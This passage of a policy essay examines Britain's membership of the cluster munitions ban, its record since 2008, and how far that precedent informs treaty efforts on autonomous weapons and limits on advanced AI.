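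The government has extended the Act beyond the United Kingdom to the Isle of Man, but not to Diego Garcia, which leaves a legal gap. According to the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor, American forces may not need the Foreign Secretary's permission to move cluster munitions through the island. There is no public evidence that they have done so since 2010.

### Who joined and who stayed out

By September 2026 the treaty had 112 members, and another 12 states had signed without ratifying, according to Mines Action Canada (2026), one of the groups in the campaign. France, Germany, Italy, Canada, Australia and Japan joined. Of NATO's 32 members, 23 belong to the treaty. The other nine are the United States, Türkiye, Greece, Poland, Romania, Finland, Estonia, Latvia and now Lithuania. Apart from the United States, these are mostly countries on the alliance's eastern side that worry about a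 land war, although Norway, which borders Russia, launched the treaty.

The treaty's members have destroyed all the stocks they declared, a total of 1.49 million cluster munitions and 179 million submunitions. Britain accounts for more than a fifth of those submunitions. But the United States, which alone held over 700 million submunitions in 2008, has stayed out of the treaty, as have Russia, China, India, Israel and Pakistan. These governments preferred a weaker agreement under the CCW, but talks on it collapsed in 2011.

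Supporters of the treaty hoped in 2008 that stigma would restrain the countries that refused to join. A European diplomat told the Arms Control Association that the mine ban showed a norm could take hold "even without important users and stockpilers participating". Wigotski called the comparison misleading, because cluster munitions provided a much larger part of these countries' firepower than mines did.

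UN News (2025) reported that 18 countries had stopped making cluster munitions, all of them now treaty members except Argentina. But Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026), a German summary of the campaign's annual survey, lists another 18 that still produce them or reserve the right to. Israel, whose last known manufacturer had stopped, has resumed production under a three-year contract to supply the United States. In December 2025 the United States voted for the first time against the annual UN resolution supporting the treaty, and Russia cast the only other vote against it.

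The record on use by non-members also supports Wigotski. Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine all used cluster munitions between mid-2025 and mid-2026. The campaign's researchers counted 1,063 people killed or injured in 2025, at least 927 of them in Ukraine. Of those whose status the researchers knew, 87 per cent were civilians. Mines Action Canada reported that Thailand's military has confirmed using the weapons against Cambodia. In Agence Kampuchea Presse's *Third Review Conference Condemns Cluster Munitions Use* (2026), the head of Cambodia's mine action centre said the submunitions included M85s, the type Britain had defended as safe. He also put the total at six to seven million, a very large figure from one side of the conflict.

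Members have a much better record, and researchers have not confirmed any case of a state using cluster munitions after it joined. Mali may become the first. Somebody used the weapons in the north of the country in May 2026, and Mine Action Review, which monitors clearance, thinks Russia's Africa Corps may have supplied them. Mali would be responsible under the treaty even if Russian personnel working for its government had fired them.

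### Ukraine and the American transfers

The war in Ukraine strained Article 21, because Britain and the United States were arming the same country under different rules. The US government announced its first transfer of cluster munitions in July 2023, when Ukraine was short of artillery ammunition, and had announced at least seven by October 2024, according to Human Rights Watch's *cluster munitions states should uphold ban treaty* (2025). American law bars the transfer of cluster munitions with a failure rate above 1 per cent, as US senator Peter Welch's *Statement on Cluster Munitions* (2026) explains, but President Joe Biden waived the limit.

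Britain sent none. In March 2022 its ambassador Aidan Liddle, then president of the treaty's annual meeting, said he was "gravely concerned" by reports of Russian use. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak responded more mildly to the American decision, saying that Britain had signed a convention that prohibits producing or using the weapons and discourages their use. Article 21 requires members to make their best efforts to discourage other states from using them. Sunak repeated that duty without openly criticising Washington. He kept to the treaty's prohibitions, but it is hard to call his statement a best effort to discourage an ally.

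In August 2026 the State Department notified Congress of a plan to move nearly 50,000 American-made cluster munitions from Türkiye to Ukraine through private companies, including one from Bulgaria, which belongs to the treaty. Article 21 lets members cooperate with non-members in military operations, but it does not authorise members to transfer cluster munitions themselves, and the ban on assistance may also cover helping someone else transfer them. If the plan goes ahead, Bulgaria will have to decide whether a company under its jurisdiction can lawfully take part.

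### Lithuania's withdrawal and the case for leaving

Lithuania gave notice in September 2024 that it would leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions, citing the threat to its security, and its membership ended on 6 March 2025. The International Committee of the Red Cross said that no state had ever before withdrawn from a global humanitarian treaty. At least 47 countries condemned the decision.

No other member had followed Lithuania out of the cluster munitions treaty by September 2026. That is less reassuring than it seems, because Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland, which left the mine ban treaty along with Lithuania, had never joined the cluster munitions treaty and so could not leave it.

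Members met in Vientiane, the capital of Laos, from 14 to 18 September 2026 for the treaty's third review conference. They agreed a new five-year action plan, described in CEOBS's *New cluster munition action plan shows continuing momentum on climate and environment* (2026), and condemned any use of the weapons by anyone. They found it harder to agree on wording about Lithuania's withdrawal. A working paper for the meeting from the Convention on Cluster Munitions (2026) listed it among the treaty's challenges but called it an exercise of "national sovereignty".

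In 2025 the British think tank Policy Exchange argued that Britain should leave the treaty. The war in Ukraine has made the military argument for cluster munitions stronger than it looked in 2008. Two large armies are again fighting over wide areas with massed artillery, and an army that is short of shells gets more effect from each one if it scatters submunitions. Russia, the enemy British planners have most in mind, has never accepted the ban.

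Peter Herby and Tamar Gabelnick replied to the same military argument, as it applied to NATO, in *No, NATO doesn’t need to return to failed cluster munitions* (2024), pointing out that many more accurate and reliable weapons had become available since the Cold War. Gabelnick now directs the Cluster Munition Coalition, so she is not neutral, but Britain's choice of guided rockets supports the point. Their argument is weaker where guided weapons are scarce or the enemy can jam their satellite signals, as Russia has done in Ukraine.

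Leaving the treaty would also achieve little in the short term. Britain has no cluster munitions and no factories that make them, and the 2010 Act would remain in force until Parliament repealed it. Most of Britain's European allies would still belong to the treaty. Article 21, which covers military cooperation with non-members, would let them fight beside British forces, but they could not supply those forces with cluster munitions.

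The government has not taken Policy Exchange's advice. Britain remains a member, and the Foreign Office took part in a discussion of clearance work at the Vientiane conference.

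## The British decision as a precedent for autonomous weapons and advanced AI

Campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons have taken the Oslo process as a model. These weapons, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Governments have discussed them in the CCW since 2014. Most members want a legally binding agreement, but a few military powers have used the consensus rule to block one, much as they did with cluster munitions.

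### The case for leaving the CCW

Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022), a joint report with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, argues that the CCW is deadlocked because its members have no common purpose, decide by consensus and set no deadlines, and because some of them try to shut campaigners out. In March 2022 Russia refused to adopt the meeting's agenda, claiming that sanctions over its invasion of Ukraine had kept its delegates from travelling, and the dispute took up two of the five days.

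The report calls for talks elsewhere, with an agreed aim, majority voting, a firm deadline and wide participation. The resulting treaty would ban autonomous weapons that inherently lack "meaningful human control" and those that target people, and would regulate the rest. Supporters of this approach consider control meaningful only if people can understand and predict what a weapon will do, and if its operation is limited in area and time.

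Bonnie Docherty, who teaches at the Harvard clinic and is a senior researcher at Human Rights Watch, made the cluster munitions treaty her main example in an article for Just Security (2023). She credits the Oslo process with several advantages. States had to accept its aim before taking part, and they agreed early on to finish within two years. The rules allowed decisions by vote, so no state had a veto, though the conference never needed to vote. Campaigners and survivors took part alongside governments. She adds that the UN General Assembly could offer similar conditions, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons.

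Britain's experience in Dublin supports her point about voting. In the CCW, Britain could have blocked any text that lacked a transition period, but in Dublin it had to give way.

Her point about a common aim is less convincing. She writes that participants committed themselves to prohibit cluster munitions, but the Oslo Declaration was vague enough for Britain to endorse it and keep defending the M85. If Norway had demanded agreement on the M85 at the start, Britain would probably have stayed away. Anyone organising talks on autonomous weapons would have to make a similar choice about how precisely to define "meaningful human control" at the start. A vague definition would attract more governments and postpone the argument about which weapons it covers.

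The British case also supports an argument that Docherty does not make, that a reluctant military power may join a ban late. Britain spent more than a year trying to weaken the treaty before joining, but it took part in the negotiations throughout, and other governments could press it there to justify each exemption. The United States and Russia stayed out of the negotiations and never faced that pressure.

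British campaigners appeal to national pride. At a 2025 meeting in Westminster, Andy Bailey of the UK Stop Killer Robots campaign asked for "the kind of proactive leadership" seen in the landmine and cluster munitions treaties, according to UNA-UK, the British branch of the movement that supports the United Nations. This overstates Britain's role on cluster munitions, where it led only at the very end. Bailey and Docherty both cite the treaty but don't mention Brown's decision, though it is the part of the story most relevant to whether a government in Britain's position might change its mind.

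### Where the talks stood in December 2026

In 2023 the CCW's members asked a group of government experts to draft "elements of an instrument" on autonomous weapons, without settling whether the instrument would be binding. The group's Dutch chair developed a text over the next three years, and on 5 September 2026 the experts agreed on a version of it. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described this as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. Magnus Løvold, who works for Lex International, a group that advocates a treaty, wrote in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026) that American and Russian diplomats pushed to delete or weaken provisions that had wide support.

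Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Ireland, then proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 on a new CCW protocol. On 29 October the General Assembly's disarmament committee also called for negotiations, by 163 votes to five with nine abstentions (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against. The General Assembly decides by vote and could set up its own talks, but the committee's resolution asked the CCW to "advance to negotiations", which left the decision to a body where the United States or Russia could block it.

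The CCW held its review conference in Geneva from 16 November. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the United States wanted five more years of expert work towards a non-binding instrument. The United States argued that governments could adopt voluntary rules, and update them as technology changed, faster than they could a treaty. It also argued that a treaty would create separate legal regimes for the countries that ratified it. The second argument resembles the warnings about joint operations that American officials gave during the Oslo process.

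The conference ended in the early hours of 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that Russia had refused to accept the word "negotiate". The instrument could still become a binding protocol, but the mandate does not require it. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quoted the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calling the result a "significant achievement", while Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate". On cluster munitions, the CCW's members had at least agreed to "negotiate a proposal" in 2007, when they already faced competition from the Oslo process.

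Some campaigners again want to create a rival negotiating process. Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) is subtitled "We must take the issue elsewhere." Campaigners need a government to invite the others, as Norway did in 2006, and Austria looks like the most plausible candidate. It hosted a large conference on autonomous weapons in April 2024, which its foreign minister presented as the start of a process to negotiate new law, according to Article 36's *Why the new UK government should support a treaty on autonomous weapons*.

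Estimates of support for such a process depend on what people count. *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), by Stop Killer Robots' research arm, Automated Decision Research, lists 130 states that have expressed general support for a binding agreement. It also lists 76 that have said they are ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, including 70 CCW members, a majority of the membership. Both totals, 130 and 76, are well above the 46 states that endorsed the Oslo Declaration. But a government risks little by supporting negotiations in a forum where it expects another state to block them. Joining separate talks against American wishes would be riskier, and some of the 76 might decline.

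### Britain's position

Human Rights Watch lists Britain among the states that opposed a binding protocol at the CCW's previous review conference, in 2021. The government has argued that better technology can help armed forces obey humanitarian law. In a reply to campaigners, quoted by UNA-UK, it said a binding instrument that hampered legitimate development of such technology "would be counterproductive".

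In November 2025 an MP asked whether Britain supported negotiating a treaty in 2027, and the Foreign Office minister Stephen Doughty did not say yes or no. In his reply, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons* (2025), he called the CCW the appropriate forum because it was "inclusive, expert and consensus based", which would give its conclusions the most impact. This is a reasonable objection to the Oslo model, since an agreement that bound the United States and Russia would cover far more weapons than one that left them out. But the objection depends on those two countries agreeing to something substantial, and the 2026 mandate offers little sign that they will.

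Britain has also fallen behind its allies. In September 2025, 42 states, including France, Germany and 12 other members of NATO, declared the experts' text ready for negotiation. Britain did not join them, even though they were proposing to negotiate in the forum it prefers. Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* contrasts this with Keir Starmer's speech to the General Assembly as prime minister in September 2024, in which he warned that armed forces were deploying AI "without agreed rules" and promised that Britain would "lead again". Campaigners used Brown's public commitments against him in the same way. Starmer's words are harder to use against him, because he had not endorsed a treaty, whereas Brown had endorsed the standard on which the Oslo treaty would be based.

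Other conditions are more favourable than they were in 2007. France and Germany looked to Britain for political cover within NATO then, and now they could provide it for Britain. Britain was not one of the five states that voted against the October resolution. The public also seems sympathetic. Løvold cites a 2026 survey for the Future of Life Institute in which 94 per cent of British respondents supported a treaty to control the use of AI weapons. As with the 2008 poll on cluster bombs, campaigners commissioned the survey, and respondents could favour control without favouring a ban.

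### How far the comparison holds

Docherty compares the two kinds of weapon on only one point, the fear that both will harm civilians indiscriminately. A defence ministry deciding whether to accept a treaty would also consider several other points.

Britain was a serious military power in 2008, with nuclear weapons and a permanent seat on the UN Security Council. But the United States held about 18 times as many submunitions and stayed out of the treaty, as did Russia and China. Brown's decision is therefore better evidence of how America's allies might respond to a weapons ban than of how the largest powers might. Docherty argues that the stigma against cluster munitions also restrains countries outside the treaty. Writing in May 2023, she pointed out that the United States had used them only once since 2003, and that NATO states had refused Ukraine's request for them. Less than two months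 later, the United States announced its first transfer of cluster munitions to Ukraine.

**Evidence of harm.** By 2008 campaigners against cluster munitions had casualty records and field data. The evidence on autonomous weapons is much thinner. In the working paper that Edwards describes, the United States says nobody has established that these weapons are inherently indiscriminate, and argues that autonomous functions can reduce the risk to civilians. Løvold refers to reports of civilian deaths from autonomous weapons in Ukraine, but such harm will be hard to measure. Clearance teams could count unexploded M85s on the ground, whereas investigators of a drone strike may find the wreckage and the victims but be unable to tell whether a person or the software chose the target.

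States can ban a weapon without waiting for it to injure people. CCW members prohibited blinding laser weapons in 1995, before armies had brought them into general use. In its timing, that ban is a closer precedent for autonomous weapons than the ban on cluster munitions. It is a weaker precedent on military value, because armies had other ways to achieve what a blinding laser would do.

**Military value.** Brown gave up weapons that retired generals thought the army could do without, and guided rockets were already replacing some of them. But autonomy is becoming more useful. An enemy can jam the radio link between a drone and its operator, so armies have a strong reason to build drones that can finish an attack alone. Campaigners can reply that they are asking governments to give up only some autonomous weapons. The treaty Human Rights Watch proposes would still allow systems under meaningful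 human control to attack military equipment, which could include shooting down missiles and drones.

The cluster munitions treaty is an awkward model for rules on autonomous weapons. It exempts shells such as the SMArt 155, partly because their submunitions find their own targets. The negotiators in effect treated a limited kind of machine targeting as a protection for civilians, which supports the American argument. The exemption also supports the campaigners' argument, because those submunitions search a small area for a short time, and campaigners want similar limits on autonomous weapons in general.

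Britain could count its cluster munitions and report when the last one had gone, but a government cannot verify limits on autonomy this way, because engineers can change how a drone chooses targets by changing its software. The image recognition involved also has many civilian uses. At the Westminster meeting, Noah Sylvia of the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank, said the boundaries of autonomy were often unclear because decisions could be spread between software on board a weapon and systems in the cloud.

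Docherty suggested there that the law should require human control and accountability instead of listing prohibited technologies. This would keep a treaty from going out of date, but it would not show outsiders whether a soldier had really approved a strike. It also would not settle what counts as approval when an operator has only a few seconds to decide. The panel agreed that such cases fall short of meaningful control.

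Software also makes it harder to separate one ally's role in a joint operation from another's. A British officer can refuse to ask an American squadron for a cluster bomb. But if allied forces share a network that finds targets and assigns weapons to them, British personnel may contribute to an autonomous attack without making a separate request for it. An equivalent of Article 21 for autonomous weapons would have to cover much more of what allies do together, and could leave a British commitment with little practical effect.

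The ban on cluster munitions does some good even while Russia ignores it, because the submunitions Britain has destroyed can no longer kill anyone. Restraint on autonomous weapons would also protect civilians wherever members fight, but it is unclear how much it would weaken members against an enemy that had accepted no limits. UNA-UK quotes the British government's 2025 Strategic Defence Review as warning that competitors "are unlikely to adhere to common ethical standards". If weapons that act without human approval proved better in combat than those that wait for it, members would come under heavy pressure to leave a treaty restricting them, as Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty when it felt threatened. A narrower treaty that banned only weapons that target people would be easier to sustain but would prevent less harm.

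### Limits on advanced AI

Supporters of international limits on advanced AI want to restrict the training or use of the most capable general-purpose systems. Some fear that developers will lose control of these systems, and others fear that one country will use them to dominate the rest. The cluster munitions treaty is a poor model for either danger because it began with willing states and went ahead without the largest holders of the weapons. The United States and China lead in advanced AI, and a treaty without them would leave most of the risk in place. Even a treaty that included them could fail if one developer continued in secret.

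Brown's decision is also a weak guide to how either country would behave, because he gave up a weapon of declining value. Governments see advanced AI as a source of economic and military strength with no obvious substitute, and the British case does not show that a state will give up something it considers decisive.

Limits on advanced AI might be easier to verify than limits on autonomous weapons in one respect. Training the most capable systems takes large data centres full of specialised chips, which inspectors could find and count more readily than they could examine the software in a drone. But anyone who obtains a copy of a trained system can run it elsewhere, and better methods reduce the computing power needed to train another of equal ability. Replacing a destroyed stockpile of M85s would require a new factory, whereas limits on AI would need continual inspection and frequent revision.
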